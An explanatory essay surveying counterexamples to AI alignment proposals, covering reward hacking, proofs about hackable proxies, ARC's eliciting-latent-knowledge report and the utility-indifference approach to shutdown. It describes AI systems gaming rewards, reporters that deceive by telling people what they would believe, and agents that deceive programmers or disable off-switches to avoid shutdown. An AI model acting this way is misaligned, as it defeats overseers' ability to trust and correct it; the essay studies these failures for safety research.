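# Published counterexamples to AI alignment proposals as a record of dead ends

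## What it means to refute an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, call a system aligned if its behaviour accords with the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity. Researchers have proposed methods for achieving this since the early 2000s, and have also published cases in which those methods, quite often their own, go wrong.

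Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. A program runs the network on an example, calculates a loss that measures how far the output falls short, slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this many times. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a game-playing program or a robot. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which actions receive a numerical score called the reward and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent.

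Theorists often use a utility function, a more abstract relative of reward that assigns a number to every possible outcome. An ideal agent in this sense always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Burden and colleagues point out that humans do not obviously choose this way, and that very capable AI systems might not either. That doubt applies to any argument that assumes an ideal agent.

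An alignment proposal, or scheme, describes a method for making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. It might specify a reward, a way of collecting human judgements, a change to an agent's utility function, or an arrangement in which one AI system checks another. It usually comes with a general claim that a system built this way will behave as intended, including in situations that nobody thought of during training. A single case in which the system misbehaves can refute such a claim.

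### A robot that covers its camera

Suppose a developer wants a robot to keep an office clean. She proposes to fit it with a camera and give it one point for every minute in which the camera detects no dirt. During training, the robot happens to hang a cleaning cloth over the lens. It then earns a point every minute while the dirt remains. This example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot rewarded for not seeing messes closes its eyes.

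Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, and it does not mean the robot is broken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the difference between the reward a designer imagines and the reward the designer implements, but training uses only the implemented reward.

The cloth over the lens is a counterexample, a specific case in which a proposal gives a bad result when carried out as described. If the developer had wired the camera wrongly, a dirty office would not refute her proposal.

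The case certainly refutes this reward with this sensor. The same trick also works against a second camera on the robot's other side, or against any reward computed from a sensor that the robot can block. The set of proposals and assumptions to which a counterexample applies is its scope. A reward that depends on an inspector walking round the office is outside the scope of this one, though it may have other problems. The case also doesn't show that every reward fails. Amodei and colleagues note that, in principle, some reward defined on the robot's own actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal, but it is often far too complicated to use.

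A repair is a change to a proposal that removes a known counterexample. The developer could reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, so that covering its camera earns nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could then make messes in order to clean them. If she instead rewards it in proportion to the cleaning supplies it uses, since a busy cleaner uses more bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also consider capping the total reward. A cap helps against rare strategies with enormous rewards, but it doesn't stop the robot from covering its camera, because a robot that sees no dirt collects only the ordinary full score.

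Gregory Currie, writing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how mathematical proofs develop, distinguishes a counterexample that refutes one premise of an argument from one that refutes the conclusion. If only a premise is refuted, someone can replace it and keep the conclusion. In the case of the cleaning robot, the false premise is that an office with no visible dirt is clean. The developer can give up that premise and still hope to train the robot by reward.

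Sometimes every replacement for a failed proposal fails too. The reference entry *patch resistant* describes a designer who wants an AI system to do good and starts by having it maximise smiling, since happy people smile. The system proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. The designer switches the target to the brain states that normally produce smiles, and the system proposes heroin. She excludes artificial drugs, and it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. According to the entry, human values are complicated and each target is simple, so maximising the target keeps producing outcomes people would hate. The entry warns against simple fixes but leaves open that a more thorough solution exists.

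A dead end is a proposal, or a whole family of them, that researchers have given up because no known repair survives the counterexamples. The covered camera alone does not make sensor-based rewards a dead end; somebody also has to try the obvious repairs and find that they fail. Even then the verdict is provisional, because a new repair can reopen the question.

### Proofs about a whole kind of method

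A proof can do in one step what no pile of failing cases can, which is to rule out every method of a given kind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out such a proof for rewards, and they too begin with a cleaning robot. Theirs looks after an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point but gives the robot a simpler reward, a proxy. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π (a rule for behaving) can expect, and P(π) for its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

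P(π) < P(π′) while T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises its score but makes the result worse. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would much prefer the other two rooms clean. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the eight possible choices of rooms, so the proxy is safe.

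The proxy stops being safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on the toss of a coin and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first 0.5 and the second 0, while the owner's true reward scores them 0.5 and 1, so the two rank the policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score, or if the two rank all policies identically.

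If policies may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result, an unhackable proxy cannot simplify the true reward when neither is constant. Two such rewards share a best policy and a worst one. For each λ between 0 and 1, a blend follows the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. The blend's expected value rises steadily with λ on both rewards, so any other policy π matches exactly one blend on the true reward, at λ = α, and exactly one on the proxy, at λ = β. If α and β differed, a blend halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and any two policies that differ on the true reward also differ on the proxy.

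This result is much stronger than the cloth over the lens, but it depends on assumptions. Skalse and colleagues assumed a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the present situation and action. They also proved that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists if the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, so limiting what the robot can do could avoid the problem. A hackable proxy also does not always lead to hacking. In an earlier experiment that Skalse and colleagues describe, Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies, trained agents on them, and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

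Other proofs concern checking whether a finished system is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts Agarwal's 2026 proof that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known exact method stays fast as the networks grow. For systems able to carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a companion result that no universal procedure for certifying highly expressive systems can avoid all mistakes, cover every case and finish in a practical time all at once. These theorems are about the worst case over all systems, so a developer may still be able to check a narrow property of a system that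 she designed for easy checking.

### Work that simply stopped

Researchers also drop methods that nobody has refuted, because money runs out, a student graduates, or the people involved lose interest or change their minds about what is urgent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in further speculative alignment work, believing that current strategies would be enough. His departure is evidence of what one well-informed person expects, but not evidence against any method he might otherwise have worked on.

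A refuted method and an unfinished one can look the same from outside, since in both cases the papers stop. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey that sorted recent work into about 70 research agendas in 2025, moves inactive ones to a "Graveyard", which its *Methodology* page describes only as "known to be inactive". A newcomer who finds an agenda there has to look elsewhere to learn why work on it ended.

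Methods also stay in use after a sound refutation. Skalse and colleagues concluded that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, but they did not ask developers to give them up. They recommended learning a policy from such a reward in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats hackable rewards as an everyday practical problem and gives examples such as a language model that writes long explanations because its learned reward associates length with quality.

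### Four ways to reach a refutation

The easiest way to refute an alignment proposal is to work out on paper a hypothetical case in which it fails. Such a case can show that the proposal isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. The main example is the work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, discard a strategy as soon as they find any case that defeats it, however unlikely, so long as the case is logically consistent and physically possible. Their reason is that a method that works on today's systems may break soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another.

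A hypothetical counterexample can itself be wrong. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes one he built against a proposal for having people learn an AI system's model of the world. In it, the system simulates the world atom by atom, and people cannot connect the atoms to anything they care about. He then noticed that the system would have to simulate the computer it runs on in full detail, which is impossible. But a system whose concepts are merely lower-level than ours, or just alien, raises the same difficulty, so he went back to looking for a better proposal.

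A simple model can be used to prove that a failure follows from stated assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that real systems satisfy them. Researchers used this kind of proof against utility indifference, a method that adjusts an agent's goals so that it expects to gain nothing by causing or preventing a press of its off-switch.

Some proposals require people to perform a task, and an experiment can establish whether they manage it, at least for the participants and questions studied. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Humans can act as the debaters long before AI systems are good enough to do so.

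Finally, a test of a running system can show that a failure occurs in at least one system, though larger or differently trained systems may behave differently. Skalse and colleagues mention a real case similar to the covered camera, in which a robot, instead of grasping an object, placed itself between the object and the camera and fooled the model that computed its reward.

### The record

The record consists of published papers, reports, posts and comments in which researchers describe proposals and their counterexamples. Researchers add to it partly because of a norm from computer security, where people earn trust by breaking things. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* applies this norm to alignment and advises newcomers to expose demonstrable flaws in existing solutions before attempting whole solutions. A commenter there doubts that the norm transfers, arguing that "we couldn't break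 it" is usually the best evidence available when designing ciphers, whereas alignment researchers may be able to establish much more.

The record can save researchers from repeating old mistakes only if it includes the mistakes, their scope and the repairs that failed. It may be far from complete. The Shallow Review's compilers searched for critiques through citations and forum links, found technical ones "somewhat rare", and thought their own coverage was likely to be severely lacking. It is also an open question whether later researchers can find the relevant counterexample, see whether it applies to their idea, and choose better because of it. Those researchers now include AI agents, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes setting such agents to devise training methods of their own.

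## Hypothetical cases: the report on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues wrote their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021. They propose a way to get an AI system to report what it knows, invent a situation in which the proposal gives a bad result, then try a different proposal, for nine rounds. None of the nine proposals, which they call strategies, works in every case they could think of. The report contains no experiments or theorems.

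### The vault and the diamond

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, moving parts that can stop or trap a robber. Coordinating them well is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The main part of that system is a neural network called the predictor. Given the video so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, it predicts the video the camera would record next. A second network, trained on human judgements, scores the predicted video. A search program repeats this for many sequences, and the vault carries out the one with the best score.

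People can follow a simple sequence of actions step by step, but they can judge a complicated one only by its predicted video. A complicated sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a robber takes the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search would select that sequence as readily as one that keeps the diamond safe.

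This case is much like the robot that hung a cloth over its lens, except that the SmartVault contains a predictor, which has to account for the screen to get the video right. If it left out the screen, it would predict a video of the robbery. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The report calls such information latent knowledge because it affects the output without appearing in it. An owner who could ask about it could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

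The owner could also install more cameras and point them at one another. The authors think this is a sensible precaution but do not want to depend on it, because a system that makes sufficiently elaborate plans may get around any set of sensors. She would have to keep improving the sensors as the system's plans improved.

The report instead proposes adding a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand.

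### Two reporters with the same score

To see what training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows lead to it. For instance, "robber enters" might have an arrow to "alarm rings". Someone who observes a few of the variables can then calculate probabilities for the others, which is called inference. The authors do not think a real neural network would work so neatly, but one could, so they require a strategy to succeed in that case.

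The predictor fixes the variables for the video so far and for the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later video. People have a different net, in which one variable might be the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might lack that variable and instead have one for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

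The authors want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. Here it would go through the points in space, find the diamond, and check which value of the human variable that point falls under. They fear that training will produce a human simulator, which takes only the videos and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

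The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones correctly. The developers let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see, and they train the reporter to match people's answers. The table shows how both reporters answer when asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
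|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only situations like those in the top two rows occur in training. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so they have the same loss and the data give no reason to expect one rather than the other. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator has a lower loss because it makes the same mistake. The authors mostly set such errors aside. They think developers could make them rare, for example by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and that choosing between two equally accurate reporters is the harder problem.

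Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help, because a system that answers with whatever people are most likely to believe will answer yes to that question. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with an imagined language model.

### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases that defeat them. One person can play both parts, as Christiano does in *My research methodology*. A round has five steps, and training on easy questions serves as the example:

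1. The builder proposes a training strategy (train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently).
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which it might fail (the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets).
3. The builder describes the reporter she hopes to get in that case (the direct translator).
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead (the human simulator).
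5. The builder may object that the case is implausible. She can ask for more detail and look for contradictions in it, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If her objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. If it fails, she needs a new strategy.

For a case to count, the breaker must show that the system understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The system understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good case because the wrong answer is plain, but one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether the diamond is still there. It is clearest that the system knows its answer is wrong when it correctly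 predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on judgement instead. It argues that this has not mattered yet, because in every case so far the reporter is wrong about something as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room.

The report also leaves most strategies vague on purpose. A breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies at once, and the builder adds detail only if that proves difficult. But either player must be able to be more precise on request, just as a mathematician who sketches a proof should be able to write it out. If someone tried and failed to make a vague counterexample precise, the authors would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

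### Better training data

The human simulator is a counterexample to the first strategy because every label in the data comes from a person watching the video. The next strategy takes the labels from someone with more information. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives a wrong answer in training, so its loss goes up.

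The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which still reasons entirely within the human Bayes net but does so as well as possible. It recognises the operator's trick whenever the predictor does, so the direct translator no longer has any advantage in training. Later, the vault's AI system finds an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The human net has no variable for this property, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

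If the problem is that people don't understand transistors well enough, AI assistants could teach them. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants, including debate. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do their best. A well-taught operator can then invent tricks that depend on the new knowledge, and a model that simulates an observer without that knowledge gets them wrong.

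This strategy may require too much computation. ARC is looking for a competitive solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system with no safeguards. The predictor acquires its knowledge by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the loss, while people and their assistants learn by reading, arguing and experimenting. These processes may need different amounts of computation. For instance, training a system to explain why a protein folds in a certain way might take far more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. In the breaker's case, the computation budget runs out before the people have learned everything the predictor contains. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget can produce then passes every test in training, but fails when the vault tampers in a way that even those people don't understand.

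This counterexample does not apply to a developer willing to pay much more. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for new strategies, a reader asked whether ELK without the cost limit counts as solved, while allowing that other counterexamples might remain. The cost limit also rules out a simpler idea from the same discussion, rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people share. A rival who left out that reward might get a better predictor, so another commenter thought the idea could work only if the loss in quality was small and developers agreed to accept it.

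The remaining data strategy, imitative generalisation, is to let people adopt whatever model gradient descent would have found. The developers train a network to forecast how well a person would predict the video after adopting a given change to the human Bayes net, then search for the change that gives the best predictions. People adopt the changed net, use it to operate the vault, and label the results.

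This works if the best change adds knowledge about transistors and leaves the human ideas of a diamond and a robber intact. But the best net may contain neither idea, and someone who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to tell where the diamond was. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the difference between two sets of basic concepts an ontology mismatch. It compares the situation to receiving the code of our universe from the aliens who simulate it. We could run the code and watch ourselves walking about, but we would still have to find out which parts of it correspond to us.

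That search might be quicker than ordinary science, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But the authors could not describe how people would recognise the right match in every possible net, and a careless search would find the human simulator again. In its contest announcement, ARC told entrants that it suspected better data alone would never solve ELK.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

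If both reporters fit the data equally well, a developer can try to break the tie by some other feature. She trains the reporter to minimise

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Since the loss on the answers is the same for both reporters, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues try several penalties in turn.

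Penalizing complexity might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same length, since it depends only on the human net, but the definitions get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. Counting the people in a room is simple for a translator if the predictor works with solid bodies, but harder if it works with molecules, atoms or fields. Eventually the translator becomes longer than the simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that this example is not very realistic, and that the definitions can't keep growing forever because the physical world has finite complexity, but suggests that other kinds of mismatch could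 have the same effect.

Penalizing computation time might favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to infer its way through the human net to answer each question, whereas the translator can look the answer up in work the predictor has already done. But in a net with 10¹³ variables, one answer might depend on an enormous number of them. If the training questions require only easy inference, the simulator's computation stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor, so the penalty can end up favoring the simulator. The builder would like to add questions that make the simulator work harder, but questions that require practically impossible inference, such as working out the content of an encrypted message, would defeat the translator too. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out a clever set of questions that is hard only for the simulator,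 and it describes this counterexample as much weaker than the earlier ones.

**Dependence on late results.** The predictor calculates the predicted video last. The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator can use variables calculated earlier. So the developer penalizes the reporter for all the computation that produced the values it reads, including the predictor's. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond, and leaves, and the screen rips much later. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor reaches the theft, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the rip will show on camera.

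In the breaker's example, the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet computed whether he will take the diamond, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. This reporter often stops sooner than an honest one and gets a smaller penalty. If the shortcut ever saves time in training, training can favour it, and the reporter will then miss the theft.

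A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and it would produce gibberish if someone changed the predictor's net. A human simulator uses only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. The developer can therefore add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives sensible answers. A correct translator also contains a lot of information about its predictor, so the two together may need fewer parameters than the predictor and a human simulator.

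The breaker's reporter is a human simulator that has memorised what the predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks one random piece of the predictor against this memory and gives nonsense if the piece doesn't match, so it works with exactly one predictor. Memorising the predictor makes the reporter more complex, but only slightly if the predictor has a short description. A huge network can have a short description, for example if it simulates billions of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

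The last penalty applies to inconsistency between answers about different situations, and here the builder and breaker are most evenly matched. Suppose that a robber usually gets the diamond, but that the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. One action in the plan looks innocent but is the first step of the tampering. Given that action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, and the chance that the diamond will look safe at about 50%. People who notice the action see no significance in it, so a human simulator that sees a safe-looking diamond treats tampering and a stopped robber as equally likely explanations. Over many such videos, it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a rescued diamond about 25% of the time, but hardly ever both, although two independent events with those frequencies would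 coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, so a developer could look for it.

A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but it would need to know where the human net goes wrong, and finding out might require running the whole predictor many times. The breaker supposes that an intermediate model, perhaps twice the size of the human net when the predictor is 10¹² times its size, would reveal most of the errors with little computation. The authors call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open that some consistency check might work.

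### Nine features that a new strategy must handle

By early 2022 ARC had enough counterexamples to combine them. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a possible world, and requires a new strategy to work in a world that has all of them at once. An entrant could also argue that some of the features are impossible, or that they contradict one another. In the list, the "human net" includes everything people have learned from AI assistants within the budget:

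1. The two nets differ so much that a description of the direct translation between them can be very long.
2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net is as large as the breaker likes, and each human variable depends on a fixed fraction of it, so direct translation can take any amount of computation.
4. The human simulator can cheaply infer enough to match the direct translator on every question that a human questioner thinks of. (ARC could not exclude that the designer of a strategy might find a trick for generating harder questions.)
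5. A reporter can sometimes find out what people will believe before it finds out what is true.
6. The predictor's net, though very large, has a description that is simpler than the human net.
7. For some sequences of actions, the predictor correctly anticipates tampering and people see nothing suspicious.
8. After the tampering, it may be that no further action can reveal it, for example because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera's connection to the room.
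9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common, as far as people can understand, with the tampering that they can detect.

Two of these sound contradictory but can both be true. The predictor's net can be more complex than the human net and still have the simpler description if it has a great many variables, all generated by a few rules.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. In the example, people live in this world but can't see individual cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From the way these totals change, they have learned to recognise objects, such as a five-cell object that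 moves diagonally and a thirteen-cell object that moves horizontally or vertically at twice the speed.

The predictor simulates the cells. Three short rules describe how its world works, however many cells it tracks, which illustrates the sixth feature. The example also illustrates the first feature. To report whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, and the description of that pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the habits that people attribute to the object, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the description of these habits gets shorter relative to the object's size as objects get bigger. For large enough objects, the direct translator is therefore more complex than the human simulator. It is also slower, since it has to compare every cell.

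The example omits the starting state of the world, which a real predictor needs to know as well as how the world changes. A starting state that includes human beings and their psychology has no short description. The authors doubt that this is enough to make the penalty on working with many predictors succeed, but they consider the question open.

ARC also gave entrants a hint about how a breaker looks for counterexamples. If a strategy trains a system to minimise some loss, the breaker will consider a system that deliberately chooses its outputs only to minimise that loss. The builder must then show either that training would not produce such a system or that the strategy works anyway.

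### Judging a strategy by its worst case

Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as one conceivable case defeats it, partly because they worry that there may be no time for a second attempt. This approach also lets them think through many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one, and study failures that the AI systems of 2021 were too weak to exhibit. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that somebody reads every message, which is usually untrue, but a code that keeps messages private under that assumption also does so when the assumption is false. A comment on the piece adds that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one.

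The standard would be pointless if no strategy could meet it. In the report, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%. Xu put it at about a third in 2022, after the contest.

One reviewer of the report, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, found the standard strange and preferred to rank strategies by how likely they are to reduce the risk. The complaint is fair because, in the game, a strategy that fails in one contrived world counts as a failure just like one that fails nearly everywhere. A developer who had to choose between them next month would want to know the difference.

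Another criticism appeared in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest results. Xu had written that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample showing a fundamental reason why ELK was impossible. A commenter answered that this "locks out the most promising directions for solving it". The commenter argued that models are generally underdetermined, meaning that more than one fits the data. Any solution therefore has to assume something about the model's structure, but a method that must work for all models can't assume anything.

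The premise is sound. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) similarly argues that in scientific machine learning, good predictions are not enough to show that a model has found the real mechanism, because many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observed relationships. The direct translator and the human simulator are two such mechanisms.

The conclusion is only partly right. ARC requires a strategy to work for every *predictor*, but it lets the builder choose between *reporters* on any basis, and the penalties are a way of making that choice. However, she can't rely on the predictor having a convenient property that it might have lacked. Suppose every neural network anyone ever trains happens to store its information about objects in a few places that are easy to find. A penalty on complexity might then work well in practice, but ARC would still reject it because a messier network is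 conceivable. To that extent, the standard does exclude workable solutions.

Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that when every strategy looks doomed, he examines the failure stories more closely and may then adopt an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. He would adopt such an assumption late and reluctantly, whereas the commenter would start with one.

How much a rare failure matters also depends on what selects it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that if an opponent is looking for a flaw, one flaw is enough, however rare. Gradient descent is not an opponent on this view, and when a process picks from a large set of possibilities without seeking out the bad ones, what matters is how common the bad ones are.

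The SmartVault involves both kinds of selection. The search program looks for the highest-scoring plan, so if a single type of tampering fools the reporter, the search may well find it, and assuming the worst is reasonable there. But researchers can't use the game to find out how often, if ever, training produces a human simulator. They have to measure that in experiments, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal numbers of real language models.

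A hypothetical case can show what a strategy depends on. The penalty on complexity favours the right reporter only if the direct translation is shorter than a model of human reasoning. Researchers found this condition without running an experiment, and they can now ask whether real systems meet it. Christiano and colleagues expect their theoretical work to be useful in this way even if ELK has no worst-case solution.

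The authors would still use the strategies for which they had found counterexamples. If somebody handed them a powerful AI system with little warning, they would train a variety of reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when people would have seen nothing wrong is probably not simulating people. One honest reporter would be enough, provided that nobody trained the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it. The authors thought this might well work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for systems large enough to run their own learning or planning processes internally.

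The game's rules are also less exact than those of the fields it imitates. When a computer scientist claims that an algorithm is slow on a particular network of points, she can write down the whole network and count the steps. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that nobody can write down a story about the world that completely, so his sense of what counts as a hard case is less well grounded. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked him how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him abandon an algorithm, he replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

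## Proofs in a simple model: the flaws of utility indifference

Nobody can fully specify the SmartVault's world, but a simple model of an AI system with an off-switch fits on half a page. Researchers can therefore prove that a proposal fails in the model and see which assumptions the failure depends on. The best-known proofs of this kind concern utility indifference, the attempt to design an agent with no preference about whether anyone presses the switch.

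An ideal agent has a reason to resist the shutdown switch even if it doesn't value its own survival. An agent whose utility function counts paperclips expects fewer of them after a shutdown, so it gains by disabling the switch or deceiving the people who might press it. Adding a shutdown routine to its code doesn't help for long, because an agent that can edit its own code gains by deleting the routine.

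### A detonator and a random event

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system whose goals nobody fully understands and a person nearby with a finger on a detonator. A capable system that meant to turn against people would first seize the detonator. Armstrong wanted to make the system value its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful rebellion. It would then have no reason to seize the detonator, because a plan that skips that step is more likely to work.

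His method doesn't require anyone to understand the system's utility function, u. A random event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. For each history that could lead up to this event, there is a group of possible worlds in which the explosion follows and a group in which it doesn't. Armstrong leaves u unchanged in the worlds without an explosion. In the others he replaces it with

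v = u − (average u with the explosion) + (average u without it).

Both groups now have the same average. Armstrong proved that, until the random event happens, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion. Even if people make the explosion almost certain, the agent will still plan as if it would never happen.

He also warned that a system able to redesign itself might get round the adjustment without removing it, for example by raising the value of rebellion in situations the adjustment doesn't cover.

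### Five criteria and three steps

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They chose shutdown as the simplest kind of correction, and did not expect anyone to build their shutdown button into a real machine.

In their set-up the programmers have a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards safe shutdown. They want to combine the two into a single function U that meets five criteria:

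1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, with a probability that may depend on a₁. The agent observes what they did and takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of U.

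The obvious combination is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal operation has a utility of 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can deceive the programmers, which lowers the utility of normal operation to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. If shutdown has a utility of 2, an honest agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and a deceptive one expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If shutdown has a utility of 20, the agent gains by provoking a press instead. If doing so raises the chance of a press to 90% and again lowers the utility of normal operation to 9, the agent expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, compared with 15 for doing nothing. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results.

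Neither trick benefits the agent if shutdown is worth exactly 10, but a value the programmers fix in advance will not stay right. An agent that wins the lottery expects more from normal operation than before, so it again has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's method, in which the compensation adjusts itself:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

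U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the cases where the agent takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. The compensation f(a₁) is the utility the agent would have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down.

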